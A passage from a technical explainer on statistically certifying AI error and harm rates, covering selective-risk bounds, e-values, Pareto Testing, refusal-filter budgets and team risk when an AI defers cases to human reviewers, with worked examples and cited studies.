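At two months nearly everyone is low-risk, and the band selects almost as many patients as the fixed sequence. At three months it selects 151 fewer, all of whom might have avoided harsher treatment.

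The comparison slightly understates the band's value, because the limit stayed at 10% throughout and nobody used the extra freedom the band provides. If the doctors had relaxed the limit to 12% after seeing the three-month results, only the band's guarantee would still have applied. The fixed sequence also selected fewer patients than the band in simulations with small calibration sets, where noise can stop it too early.

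### Dividing one band by another

Selective risk can rise or fall as coverage grows, so the inequality for monotone losses doesn't apply to it. But selective risk is the ratio of joint risk to coverage, and neither of those decreases as the threshold is lowered.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest bounding the two parts separately. Let û(t) be the measured coverage at threshold t and Ĵ(t) the measured joint risk. Give each part half of δ, so that the margin from Massart's result is

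w = √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

With probability at least 1 − δ/2, the true joint risk is at most Ĵ(t) + w at every threshold. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, the true coverage is at least û(t) − w at every threshold. Both statements hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, and dividing the first by the second gives

R(t) ≤ (Ĵ(t) + w) / (û(t) − w), wherever û(t) > w.

(Massart's result is about the share of cases that score above a threshold. It covers joint risk too, because one can pretend that every correct answer has a score below all the thresholds. The cases left above a threshold are then exactly the errors.)

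If a threshold has 50% coverage and 2% joint risk on 2,000 calibration cases, the system acts on 1,000 cases and gets 40 wrong, so the measured selective risk is 4%. With a δ of 5%, the margin w is 3.04 percentage points, and the upper bound on selective risk is 5.04/46.96, or about 10.7%. Leaving the e in the formula would raise the bound to 11.6%. If this one threshold had been fixed in advance, its Clopper–Pearson upper bound would be about 5.2%.

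Most of the gap comes from the numerator, the joint risk. A margin of three points is about right for a quantity near 50%, where sampling error is greatest. With 2,000 cases, the estimate of a 2% joint risk has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, so the margin is nearly ten times as large. The division also assumes that the joint risk is underestimated and the coverage overestimated, both by the full margin.

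For plain right-or-wrong losses, two familiar methods give tighter bounds: Clopper–Pearson with a Bonferroni correction over 100 preset thresholds, or choosing on half of the data and testing on the other half. With the same measured rates, the upper bounds come out as follows:

| Method | Upper bound at 4% measured risk | What the operator can decide after looking |
|---|---|---|
| One preset threshold | 5.2% | The risk limit |
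| Half the data to choose, half to test | 5.8% | Any threshold, once |
| Clopper–Pearson at 100 preset thresholds | 6.5% | Any of the 100, repeatedly |
| Ratio of two bands | 10.7% | Any threshold, repeatedly |

If the developer splits the data, a second try needs fresh labels. Using the 100 preset thresholds avoids that problem and requires less than one extra percentage point, so the ratio band is hard to justify here. Its derivation is still useful when losses are graded rather than all-or-nothing, since Clopper–Pearson doesn't apply. The developer can then replace the fixed margins with bootstrap ones, which adapt to the small variance of a rare error.

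### Where cautious operators get the weakest bounds

Subtracting the measured risk from the ratio bound leaves a margin of

w(1 + R̂)/(û − w),

where R̂ is the measured selective risk. The margin grows roughly in proportion to one over coverage, and it becomes infinite when coverage falls to w. The table applies the bounds to the smooth example, in which true selective risk is 0.1c² at coverage c. It assumes 2,000 calibration cases, a δ of 5%, and error counts rounded from what the true curve predicts.

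| Coverage | Errors / cases acted on | One preset threshold | 100 preset thresholds | Ratio of two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 / 100 | 3.0% | 7.3% | over 100% |
| 10% | 0 / 200 | 1.5% | 3.7% | 43.6% |
| 25% | 3 / 500 | 1.5% | 2.8% | 14.5% |
| 50% | 25 / 1,000 | 3.5% | 4.6% | 9.1% |
| 70% | 69 / 1,400 | 6.0% | 7.1% | 9.7% |

Lowering coverage from 50% to 10% cuts the true risk from 2.5% to 0.1% but raises the ratio band's upper bound from 9.1% to 43.6%. The bound is lowest, at about 9%, near 55% coverage. An operator with a 5% risk limit therefore could not certify any coverage level, even though the true risk in every row of the table is within that limit. Lowering the bound to 5% at 50% coverage would take about 13,000 labelled cases.

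The upper edge of such a band rises on the left because the risk estimate is less certain there. A reader who took that edge for the risk itself would mistakenly conclude that the system is safest when it handles about half of the cases.

The 100 Clopper–Pearson bounds have a milder form of the same problem. At 5% coverage the system has made no errors, yet the bound is 7.3%. A developer who expects to start at low coverage can plan for this by giving that threshold a larger Bonferroni share, since the shares only have to add up to δ and be fixed in advance. If the true risk were 5%, the probability of 100 correct answers in a row would be about 0.6%, so a share of 0.6 percentage points out of the total 5 would be enough to certify that threshold at a 5% limit. The other 99 thresholds would split the remaining 4.4 points, which would loosen their bounds only slightly.

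Another option avoids the division but requires fixing α first. As in Yu and Liu's certificate, the test is whether joint risk minus α times coverage is at most zero. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Private Anytime Selective-Risk Certification for Federated Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, bound that difference and separately require coverage of at least 5%. The operator can still choose the threshold and the stopping time after looking. They apply the method to a language model that answers from retrieved documents. The calibration data is held by several organisations that share only summary counts, with noise added where privacy requires it.

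The bounds held at every threshold and every round in all the trials, but they seldom allowed the system to accept any answers. The procedure never certified the main target, a 10% error rate, on either of two datasets. It also never certified a 20% target on RAGTruth, a set of model answers in which people marked unsupported claims. On question answering from HaluEval, a similar benchmark, it certified the 20% target in all 200 trials without privacy noise. Even then, the system accepted only 14% of answers, and their average error rate on held-out data was 10.5%, about half the 20% limit.

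### Choosing the failure probability late

So far the operator has chosen α late, with δ fixed. Some would like to do the reverse and decide after the test how strong a certificate to claim. Chugg, Lardy and colleagues (2026), in *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing*, describe an epidemiologist who reports significance at the 1% level when the p-value is 0.01 and at the 5% level when it is 0.05. If she would do this for any p-value up to 0.10, her true rate of false alarms is 10%, whichever level she writes down. (Statisticians usually call this level α. In the terms used here it is δ.)

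E-values offer a way round this. An e-value is a nonnegative number that the developer calculates from the data so that its average is at most 1 if the threshold is unsafe. We can think of it as the final wealth of the imaginary gambler from the betting bounds, who starts with one unit and bets that the threshold is safe. If the threshold is unsafe, the game is fair or worse, and the gambler's chance of ending with at least 1/δ is no more than δ. The developer can therefore certify the threshold when the e-value reaches 1/δ.

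Suppose the limit is 5% and the gambler bets as if the true risk were 1%. Each right answer multiplies the stake by 0.99/0.95, and each error multiplies it by 0.01/0.05. At a true risk of exactly 5% these factors average 1, and at any higher risk they average less. After 45 right answers in a row the e-value is 6.4, which supports a certificate at δ = 1/6.4, or 15.6%. The ordinary p-value for the same record is 9.9%. The system needs 56 right answers in a row to reach 10% with this e-value, compared with 45 for the p-value.

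In return, the operator can pick δ after seeing the e-value. Writing δ̂ for the level chosen in this way, the guarantee is

E[1{wrong certificate at level δ̂} / δ̂] ≤ 1,

where the term in curly brackets counts 1 if the developer certifies an unsafe threshold and 0 otherwise. A wrong certificate at the 10% level therefore counts as 10, and one at the 1% level counts as 100. Averaged over all possible calibration samples, including those that give no certificate, the total penalty can't exceed 1. If δ is fixed in advance, the formula reduces to the usual promise that the chance of a wrong certificate is at most δ.

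Ordinary p-values break this rule badly. Suppose a threshold's true risk is exactly at the limit and its p-value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If an operator certifies the threshold whenever the p-value is below 10%, and claims a level equal to the p-value or 0.1%, whichever is larger, the average penalty is 5.6. Without the 0.1% minimum, the average is infinite. Hartog and Lei (2026), in *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values*, prove the same for a standard p-value method that tests many hypotheses at once.

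The e-value guarantee is weaker than it may sound because it no longer gives a single error rate. Chugg, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) stress in *Post-Hoc Large-Sample Statistical Inference* that the bounds shouldn't be expected to hold a fixed share of the time over many experiments. For example, an operator could issue wrong 1% certificates in 0.5% of samples and wrong 10% certificates in another 5%. The average penalty would be exactly 1, but the overall chance of a wrong certificate would be 5.5%. In general, the guarantee ensures only that this chance is no higher than the largest δ the operator would ever have accepted. That may not help a regulator who wants to know how often certificates fail, but it is exactly what an insurer needs if payouts are proportional to 1/δ.

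Choosing δ late also requires more data. For estimating an average from a large sample, the best e-value interval at the 5% level is about 39% wider than the ordinary one, so it needs nearly twice as many cases to be as narrow. Even that width is possible only if the developer correctly guesses the final level when setting up the bets. But Chugg and colleagues found that a poor guess widens the interval by at most 18% when the guess and the final level are both between 0.1% and 20%.

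E-values can also account for a search over settings. In one procedure that Hartog and Lei study, the developer computes an e-value for each setting and averages them within every group of settings. A setting passes at level δ if the average is at least 1/δ in every group that contains it. The procedure works no matter how the tests depend on each other, and the operator can choose both the setting and δ after seeing the results. The risk limit α must still be fixed beforehand, because each e-value tests only one α. Hartog and Lei warn that, when the sample size is fixed and good p-values are available, the best e-values can be much less powerful. An operator who is willing to fix δ at 5% therefore has little reason to use them.

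### Looking again as data accumulate

Calibration data often arrive in batches, and operators like to check after each one whether the system has passed, but every check is another chance to be misled. *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction* (Foo and Chang, 2026) simulated a medical risk model with 40 patient profiles placed exactly on the boundary between referral and no referral, so an interval that excluded the boundary would justify a decision that the true risk didn't support. With ordinary 95% intervals, at least one profile's interval excluded the boundary in 18.9% of simulations after a single look and in 76.2% over 20 looks.

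Widening the intervals with a Bonferroni correction for all 800 combinations of look and profile reduced failures to 0.4%, far below the 5% that the method allows. The correction is conservative because it doesn't account for the fact that successive looks, like neighbouring thresholds, share most of their data.

Clinical trials often use alpha-spending, in which the analysts divide the permitted failure probability among a few planned looks. Both methods need a schedule fixed in advance. The gambler's running wealth works better for an operator who wants to look at any time. If the system is unsafe, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, however many times anyone looks. If δ is fixed in advance, the developer can certify the system once the wealth has reached 1/δ, even if it has since fallen. An operator who also wants to choose δ after seeing the data has to use the wealth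 at the moment of stopping, because Hartog and Lei's guarantee for levels chosen this way doesn't cover picking the best moment in hindsight.

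## How can several risks be certified while several settings are tuned?

Suppose an assistant has two adjustable cutoffs. It gives each request a danger score and refuses if the score is above the refusal cutoff. Otherwise, it drafts an answer, gives the draft a confidence score, and escalates the request to a person if that score is below the escalation cutoff. The developer wants at most 1% of all requests to get a harmful answer and at most 5% to get a wrong one. Within those limits, the assistant should give as many useful answers as possible.

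The developer needs to certify both risks, because settings that keep one within its limit can let the other exceed its own. Farzaneh and Simeone show this with a base station that shares radio capacity between two classes of device, each with its own limit on average delay. Over 100 random calibration samples, settings certified only for the first class broke the second class's limit 83% of the time, and settings certified only for the second class broke the first class's limit 87% of the time.

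With 20 values for each cutoff, there are 400 combinations. At δ = 5%, a Bonferroni correction allows each combination a failure probability of 0.05/400, or 0.000125. A combination with no harmful answers would then need 895 test requests to show that its harm rate is at most 1%, compared with 299 if it were the only one tested. Fixed-sequence testing avoids the correction but requires an order for the combinations, which is hard to choose with two cutoffs because it isn't obvious whether strict refusals with loose escalation are safer than the reverse.

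### Pareto Testing step by step

Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, use part of the data to find a short list of promising settings and an order for testing them. For the assistant, the method works as follows:

1. Split the labelled requests at random into a search half and a test half.
2. On the search half, measure harm, errors and usefulness for many combinations of cutoffs. Keep only the Pareto front, the combinations that no other combination dominates.
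3. For each combination on the front, calculate one p-value for the harm limit and one for the error limit, still on the search half. The larger of the two is the combined p-value.
4. Sort the front from the smallest combined p-value to the largest.
5. Go through the list in that order, calculating new combined p-values on the test half. Certify each combination whose value is below δ, and stop at the first one whose value is not.
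6. Among the certified combinations, choose the most useful.

The limits on harm and errors hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. The method also tries to maximize usefulness, but does not guarantee any particular level of it.

### Why the certificate holds

The null hypothesis for a setting is that at least one of its risks is above its limit. With p₁ for harm and p₂ for errors, the combined p-value is

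p = max(p₁, p₂).

Suppose a setting is unsafe because its harm rate is too high. It passes only if both p-values are below δ, and the p-value for harm, p₁, is below δ with probability at most δ. This bound holds whatever the error rate is and however the two measurements depend on each other. The same argument works for any number of risks, so the developer doesn't have to divide δ among them.

Extra limits make it harder for a safe setting to pass. A setting with an 80% chance of passing each of three independent tests would have only a 51% chance of passing all three.

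The rest of the proof is the same as for fixed-sequence testing. To certify any unsafe setting, the procedure must certify the first unsafe one in the list, which happens with probability at most δ.

That argument requires the developer to fix the list before using the test half. If they sorted the settings and tested them on the same requests, the top settings would be those with the luckiest results, and δ would no longer limit the chance of a wrong certificate.

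The operator may also mix certified settings at random, choosing one for each request with fixed probabilities. With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified setting has a harm rate of at most 1%. In that case, the mixture's harm rate is also at most 1%, because it is a weighted average of theirs. The same reasoning applies to errors. Mixing therefore adds no failure probability, and the operator can choose the mixing probabilities after seeing the results. Mixing can't make the assistant more useful than the best certified setting, but it helps when the operator has two things to balance, such as usefulness and staff time.

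However, the choice must not depend on the request. An operator who sent all medical questions to one setting would have no guarantee, because the certificate covers only that setting's average risk over all requests.

### A front of six settings

Suppose the developer has 2,000 labelled requests, 1,000 in each half, and finds six combinations on the front. The counts below are per 1,000 requests, and δ is 5%. The p-values come from exact binomial tests, and the useful answers were counted in the search half.

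| Setting | Useful answers | Search half: harmful / wrong | Ordering p-value | Test half: harmful / wrong | Test p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 380 | 0 / 14 | 0.00004 | 0 / 16 | 0.00004 | certified |
| B | 520 | 1 / 25 | 0.0005 | 1 / 27 | 0.0005 | certified |
| C | 560 | 2 / 22 | 0.003 | 2 / 24 | 0.003 | certified |
| D | 610 | 1 / 33 | 0.006 | 2 / 35 | 0.014 | certified |
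| E | 590 | 3 / 31 | 0.010 | 5 / 30 | 0.066 | fails |
| F | 700 | 4 / 36 | 0.029 | 4 / 37 | 0.031 | not tested |

The harm limit determines the test p-value for A, B, C and E, and the error limit determines it for D and F. The developer deploys D, the most useful of the four certified settings. A Bonferroni correction over all 400 combinations could use all 2,000 requests, but it would certify only A, B and C from this list. D's combined p-value would be about 0.0003, above the corrected threshold of 0.000125.

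F would have passed, but E failed first. This is especially frustrating because nobody would have deployed E: in the search half, D looked safer by the combined p-value and was also more useful. E was on the front only because it made slightly fewer errors than D, a difference that doesn't matter once both are expected to meet the error limit.

Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues offer an optional step that removes such settings. It compares settings only on the combined p-value and usefulness, so D dominates E and the list becomes A, B, C, D, F. F then passes with a p-value of 0.031, and the assistant gives 700 useful answers per 1,000 requests instead of 610. The developer has to take this step before looking at the test half, because removing E after it failed would amount to ignoring the stopping rule.

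### Results on five text tasks

Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues tested the method on BERT, a language model with 12 layers. They aimed to use as little computation as possible while limiting the loss of accuracy compared with the full model. They added three thresholds: one drops unimportant words from the input, one lets the model answer before the last layer, and one removes attention heads, the components that relate words to each other. A grid of 20, 18 and 18 threshold values gave 6,480 configurations, and δ was 10%.

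The five tasks were sorting news by topic (AG News), judging film reviews (IMDB), matching questions to answers (QNLI), spotting duplicate questions (QQP) and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). The calibration sets had between 3,400 and 10,000 examples. For four of the tasks, the paper gives the factor by which each method cut the number of calculations. These are the results with accuracy loss limited to 5%, averaged over 10 random splits:

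| Task | Pareto Testing | Graph over the whole grid | Order by p-value alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 3.00 | 2.89 | 2.38 |
| IMDB | 4.82 | 4.45 | 1.99 |
| QNLI | 1.59 | 1.59 | 1.50 |
| QQP | 2.18 | 2.16 | 2.15 |

The graph method starts in one part of the grid. Whenever a configuration passes its test, the method transfers that configuration's failure probability to its neighbours. The method in the last column also splits the data and tests configurations in sequence, but it doesn't restrict the list to the Pareto front, so it also tests configurations that are slower than others but about as accurate.

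Pareto Testing has a large advantage on IMDB and little or no advantage on QNLI and QQP. With a stricter limit of 2.5%, the graph method was slightly ahead on those two tasks, but on IMDB its factor was only 1.71, compared with 4.82 for Pareto Testing. When Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues limited the computation and minimised the accuracy loss instead, these three methods gave similar results.

All the methods with a valid certificate kept the rate of violations below 10%, but two shortcuts exceeded it. Among configurations whose measured accuracy loss was within the limit, one shortcut picked the one that used the least computation. The other did the same among configurations whose p-value was below δ, without correcting for the search. The shortcuts saved only slightly more computation here than the certified methods.

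In a variant closer to the assistant, the model could also abstain when its confidence was below a fourth threshold. The limit then applies to the accuracy loss among answered cases. The average loss over answered cases is a ratio, so Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues rewrite it. If A is 1 when the model answers and 0 when it abstains, the requirement is

E[A · loss + (1 − A) · α] ≤ α.

An abstention counts as a loss of α, so it can't move the average across the limit. Subtracting α from both sides gives the quantity that Yu and Liu bound in their joint certificate. This form also shows that mixing is safe for selective risk, since the left side is an ordinary average.

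On AG News, they limited this accuracy loss to 5% and set no limit on computation or abstention. The result was a set of certified points that lets an operator trade speed against coverage. Pareto Testing found a richer set with better trade-offs than ordering by p-value alone. When they also limited abstention to 10% and minimised only computation, the two methods did about equally well.

### When the search misses good settings

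Testing a grid of 6,480 configurations is feasible for a small model that has already processed the calibration examples, but may require far too much computation for an assistant that must generate new answers at every setting. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues therefore also tried ParEGO, an optimiser that uses the results so far to choose which configuration to measure next. On AG News, it performed reasonably after 50 measurements and improved with more, although the full grid was still better at some limits.

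A poor search can leave the developer with nothing useful to certify, though it can't invalidate the certificate, because unsafe settings would still fail on the test half. *Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization* (2023) points out that Pareto Testing doesn't control where its candidates fall on the front. With only ten measurements, some may be far below the risk limit, where they are safe but inefficient, and others far above it, where they can't pass. The paper instead concentrates the search close to the limit, and in its illustration this gives a better certified setting for the same number of measurements.

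If the search skipped the area around F, the assistant would give 90 fewer useful answers per 1,000 requests. The developer could not tell this from the certificate for D.

### Following several paths at once

In a single list, each setting depends on every earlier one. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Selection via Hypothesis Testing on Reliability Graphs* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2025) replaces the list with a graph. Arrows run from settings the developer expects to be more reliable to those expected to be less reliable. If a setting fails, the procedure skips everything downstream of it but continues along the other branches. In the six-setting example, if the graph had put E and F on separate branches, the procedure could have reached F despite E's failure.

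The procedure builds the graph from the search half of the data and any prior opinions about which of two settings is more reliable. It turns these comparisons into a reliability score for each setting, groups the settings into levels by score, and uses a regression to choose the arrows between neighbouring levels. Bad opinions make the procedure less efficient but don't affect its guarantee.

Farzaneh and Simeone used it to choose a prompt for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. They wanted the shortest of 100 candidate prompts that met a 20% error limit, since users often pay by length. GPT-4 Turbo supplied the prior opinions by judging which of two prompts was more likely to get a correct answer. Over 100 random splits, each with 1,000 reviews for building the graph and 1,000 for testing, the method consistently found shorter certified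 prompts than Pareto Testing or plain Learn then Test.

The guarantee is different, though. The graph method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of unsafe settings among those certified:

E[unsafe certified settings / all certified settings] ≤ δ,

where the ratio counts as zero if the list is empty. This can be much weaker than a limit on the family-wise error rate. Imagine a procedure that always certifies ten settings, one of which is always unsafe. Its false discovery rate is 10%, so it meets the requirement at δ = 10%. But the most useful setting is often the riskiest, and an operator who always picked the most useful one might choose the unsafe setting every time. The false discovery rate suits a developer who wants a list of candidates for further testing. For choosing the one setting to deploy, it doesn't limit the probability that matters.

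### Collecting labels in rounds

Pareto Testing measures every setting on its list with the same fixed set of requests. That wastes effort if people have to judge each setting's answers separately and some settings are clearly bad after fifty answers. *Adaptive Learn-then-Test* (Zecchin, Park and Simeone, 2025) tests in rounds instead. After each round, the procedure can focus the remaining testing on the most promising settings, and it stops once it has certified as many settings as the developer asked for.

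Ordinary p-values would not remain valid here, so the method uses the running wealth of the imaginary gambler described earlier. To cover several risks, the developer can assign a separate gambler to each risk and use the lowest wealth among them. This works because the smallest of several e-values is a valid e-value for the hypothesis that at least one limit is broken, just as the largest of several p-values is a valid p-value for it.

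A Bonferroni correction for many settings raises the required wealth much more than the required number of answers, because wealth multiplies with each good result. With 400 settings and δ at 5%, the poorest gambler must reach 8,000 times the initial stake, compared with 20 times for a single setting. If the risk limit is 5% and the gambler bets as if the true risk were 1%, it takes 73 answers without an error to reach 20 times the stake and 218 to reach 8,000 times.

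Testing fewer combinations saves almost nothing if the assistant's answers are already on file and one label per request is enough to score all 400 combinations. It helps most when each trial adds time, expense or risk, as with a robot that can damage itself.

### MultiRisk and the cost of refusals

Some systems apply their thresholds in a fixed order, and *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses that order to avoid a search. A draft answer goes through a series of filters. The first filter whose score is above its threshold determines the action, such as a refusal or a warning, and later filters have no effect. The developer sets a budget in advance for the average cost of each filter's interventions.

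The algorithm sets the filters one at a time, making each as strict as its budget allows. For the first filter, it adds the total cost of interventions on the n calibration cases to the largest possible cost for one unseen case, then divides by n + 1. It uses the strictest threshold that keeps the result within the budget. If each intervention has a cost of 1, the budget is 10% and there are 500 calibration cases, the filter may catch at most 49 of them. When setting each later filter, the algorithm assumes the earlier ones are slightly looser than they are, because looser filters would let more cases through.

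As in conformal risk control, the guarantee holds on average over calibration samples, with no separate failure probability δ. A test whose guarantee had to hold with 90% probability would let the first filter catch only about 40 of the 500 cases.

Joshi and colleagues tried three filters on answers that a 7-billion-parameter model gave to questions from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety. Two filters used a safety classifier, one for topics such as violent crime, weapons and self-harm, and the other for topics such as defamation and privacy. The third used perplexity, which is higher when the model assigned lower probabilities to its own words. Each filter replaced the answers it caught with a refusal. A separate model rated the helpfulness of answers and refusals. The results are averages over 10 random splits into 500 calibration and 500 test cases.

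The experiments varied one budget at a time from 10% to 50% of the largest observed cost and kept the other two at 10%. Plotting the objective against the budget gave three fronts. MultiRisk kept each cost close to its budget and had a lower (better) objective than Learn then Test with a Bonferroni correction at all three tested values of δ. A simpler version without the extra caution did about as well.

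The formulas behind these fronts measure something narrower than the trade-off between helpfulness and safety that Joshi and colleagues describe. The budgets limit the unhelpfulness of the refusals that each filter causes, but not how many harmful answers get through. The objective is the total unhelpfulness of the answers that do get through, so refusing everything would reduce it to zero. Since the answers never change, a method can lower the objective only by refusing more of them or by choosing less helpful ones to refuse. Learn then Test probably scored worse because it left part of its refusal budgets unused. MultiRisk is therefore a good way to use a fixed allowance of refusals, but the assistant's developer would still need a separate certificate for the 1% limit on harm.

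The study didn't include Pareto Testing. Joshi and colleagues argue that it would be equivalent to Learn then Test here, because making a filter stricter always causes more refusals and lowers the objective, so no setting dominates another. This removes the benefit of discarding dominated settings, but Pareto Testing would still order the settings and test them without a Bonferroni correction. The optional step that removed E from the assistant's list could also shorten this one. The experiment therefore shows the advantage over Bonferroni but doesn't include a comparison with ordered testing.

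### Certified fronts

All these methods need risk limits set in advance, but operators often want to see the trade-off first. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues suggest repeating Pareto Testing with different limits to trace a calibrated front. Each run then has its own chance of failure, so the guarantee for a single run doesn't cover an operator who picks the most attractive one after seeing all the results. For a small number of runs, dividing δ among them solves this problem. The developer could offer five pairs of limits on harm and errors, run the test for each at δ = 1%, and let the operator choose any pair afterwards with an overall failure probability of at most 5%.

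*Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control* (Zhou and Zhu, 2026) starts from the settings instead of the limits. It considers planning under uncertainty, such as deciding how much stock to order, where a planner prepares for a range of possible outcomes. One risk is miscoverage, the chance that the outcome falls outside the range. The other is regret, the extra cost compared with the best plan in hindsight. A wider range reduces miscoverage but usually makes the plan more expensive.

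For each width of the range, they report a bound on both risks:

bound = (n × measured average loss + B) / (n + 1),

where B is the largest possible loss. Plotting the pairs of bounds and removing the dominated ones gives what they call a certified Pareto frontier.

"Certified" means less here than in Pareto Testing. Zhou and Zhu prove that, for each setting separately, the bound averaged over calibration samples is at least as high as the true risk. The bound from a single sample can still be too low. With 50 cases and a true miscoverage of 5%, the bound averages 6.9% but falls below 5% in about 28% of samples. Zhou and Zhu also give a margin that makes the bound hold with a chosen probability. For miscoverage with 50 cases and δ = 10%, this margin adds about 23 percentage points.

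Even the average guarantee can fail if the planner chooses the width after looking at the curve. Zhou and Zhu therefore split the data. The planner uses the front from one half to pick a width, then reports the bounds for that width from the other half.

The tests covered four simulated problems: linear programming, stock ordering, choosing investments and finding the shortest route. With up to 50 calibration cases, the average of the bounds was reliably above the true risk, while the plain measured averages often were not. The chosen widths were close to the best ones for the planner's stated preference. Three conventional methods that aimed for 5% miscoverage had much higher regret. These results support looking at the whole trade-off before settling on a conventional figure like 5%. However, a planner who needs assurance about one particular deployment should use the wider margin.

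### Rare harms

In the assistant example, the 1% harm limit is much harder to certify than the 5% error limit. With 1,000 test requests and δ at 5%, a setting can pass the error limit with up to 38 errors, about three quarters of the allowed rate. It can pass the harm limit with at most 4 harmful answers, less than half the allowed rate. With 10,000 test requests, it could pass with up to 83 harmful answers, or about 0.8%.

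Stricter limits soon become impossible to certify with this much data. If the harm limit were 0.25%, even a setting with no harmful answers in 1,000 requests would have a p-value of about 0.08 and would fail. The number of test requests needed, assuming none of the answers is harmful, grows in proportion to one over the limit:

| Harm limit | Test requests needed at δ = 5% |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
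| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | about 300,000 |

The search half is needed in addition to this. Rare harms are a problem there too, because most settings will show no harmful answers and so can't be ranked by safety. Their order then depends on errors, and a setting with a serious but rare problem may come early in the list. The certificate remains valid, but such a setting can stop the sequence before it reaches better ones.

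The combined p-value is valid under any dependence between the risks, so the two p-values can come from different requests. The developer could check 3,000 answers for harm but only 500 for correctness, since correctness may take an expert much longer to check. Both samples must still resemble the requests the assistant will receive. Prompts written to provoke harmful answers would produce more harmful answers per label, but they wouldn't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

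## What is the error rate of the whole team when the AI defers its hardest cases?

A limit on selective or joint risk covers only the cases that the system handles alone. The people who take the other cases also make mistakes, and team risk adds these in:

T(c) = J(c) + (1 − c)·h(c).

Here J(c) is the joint risk at coverage c, and h(c) is the human error rate on the cases deferred at that coverage.

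In the smooth example, an operator with a 2.5% limit on selective risk would choose 50% coverage, where the joint risk is 1.25%. The table shows the team risk for reviewers of different skill. The last two columns assume that the reviewers' error rate is the same on every case.

| Human error on deferred cases | Team risk at 50% coverage | Best coverage | Team risk at best coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
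| 5% | 3.75% | 41% | 3.6% |
| 12% | 7.25% | 63% | 6.9% |
| 20% | 11.25% | 82% | 9.1% |

The AI alone has an error rate of 10%. The risk-coverage curve is the same in all three rows, but 50% coverage is close to the best choice in the first row and worse than no deferral in the third.

The break-even point is the AI's own error rate on the cases it gives up. At 50% coverage, the AI would get 17.5% of the deferred half wrong, so deferring helps only if people do better than that. If a(c) is the AI's error rate on the deferred cases, the reduction in errors is

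μ − T(c) = (1 − c)·(a(c) − h(c)).

The operator can find the best coverage by making a similar comparison for the next case in the AI's ranking. Let q(u) be the human error rate at position u in that ranking. If q doesn't depend on how many cases people receive, team risk changes with coverage c at the rate e(c) − q(c), the AI's marginal error rate minus the human one. The operator should therefore raise coverage as long as the AI is less likely than the reviewer to get the next case wrong.

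### Why people do worse on deferred cases

A reviewer's average error rate is a poor estimate of h(c), because cases that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too. Suppose the human error rate in the smooth example is 0.24u², a fifth lower than the AI's on every case. People are then wrong on 8% of all cases but 14% of the deferred half. A planner who used 8% for h(c) would forecast a team risk of 5.25%, lower than for either the AI or people alone. The actual risk is 8.25%, slightly worse than having people do everything. Deferral might still be worthwhile, since it halves their work.

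In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) gave deferred cases to people. Their AI looked for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti and deferred about 1% of the images. Individual volunteers who had previously labeled both easy and hard images were right 96.1% of the time. The researchers recruited 198 people online to judge 80 deferred images, chosen so that the AI was right on exactly half. With no information about the AI, the recruits were right 58.4% of the time.

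When the recruits couldn't see the AI's prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the images the AI had classified correctly but only 50.5% of those it had got wrong, which is no better than guessing. The AI was right on 57.7% of all the deferred test images. Weighted by that mix, the recruits' overall accuracy is about 59.6%, so they would have barely improved on the AI. The recruits may also have been less skilled than the volunteers, so shared difficulty may not explain the whole drop from 96%.

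Knowing that the AI had deferred made people more accurate. Each participant saw some images with no message, some with a notice that the AI had deferred, some with the AI's prediction, and some with both. The notice alone raised accuracy from 58.4% to 61.9%. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder because they expected a difficult image, but the study didn't measure effort.

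Showing the prediction lowered average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. On images where the AI was wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time. People already tended to agree with the AI where it was right, so seeing its prediction could mislead them more often than it could help. Bondi and colleagues don't expect the same pattern in every task. A system that passes a case to a person should therefore be tested with the exact screen the person will see.

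Deferral also changes the mix of cases that people receive. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) trained three deferral methods on chest X-rays, 3.2% of which belonged to the rarer class. At 90% coverage, the methods deferred 38% to 48% of the rare-class images, compared with about 10% of all images. If the test set had the same proportion of rare-class images, they would make up 12% to 16% of the reviewer's cases, roughly four to five times their share of all images.

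Pesenti and colleagues tested whether the mix of classes in the deferred cases affects people's errors. They asked 226 people to sort 150 deferred images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. Some people saw a balanced set and others saw a set dominated by one class. People with a heavily lopsided set made more mistakes on the dominant class, whichever class that was.

Research on airport screening and mammography would suggest the opposite problem, since people who search for rare targets tend to miss them. The exploratory analyses favoured a different explanation, that participants may have expected a more even mix, much as a student who has answered C five times in a row may start to doubt the next C. The participants sorted galaxies without special training, so it's uncertain how far the result applies to radiologists who know how rare a disease is.

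Workload can raise h(c) too. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) mention a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when about 50 was typical. They simulate experts whose accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then declines with each case. One simulated expert starts at 80% accuracy, peaks at 95% and can fall to 50%. Their system tracks how many cases the expert has handled and defers fewer as the expert tires.

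When reviewers tire, deferring a case can also affect their accuracy on later ones. If one more case raises a reviewer's error rate on 200 others by 0.05 percentage points, it adds 0.1 expected errors, as much as a 10% chance of error on the case itself. The fatigue-aware system beat earlier deferral methods at equal coverage, but the experts were simulated. Their accuracy depended only on workload, so a case that was hard for the AI was no harder for them. The simulation therefore leaves out the shared difficulty that Bondi and colleagues observed, and may make deferral look better than it would be with real experts.

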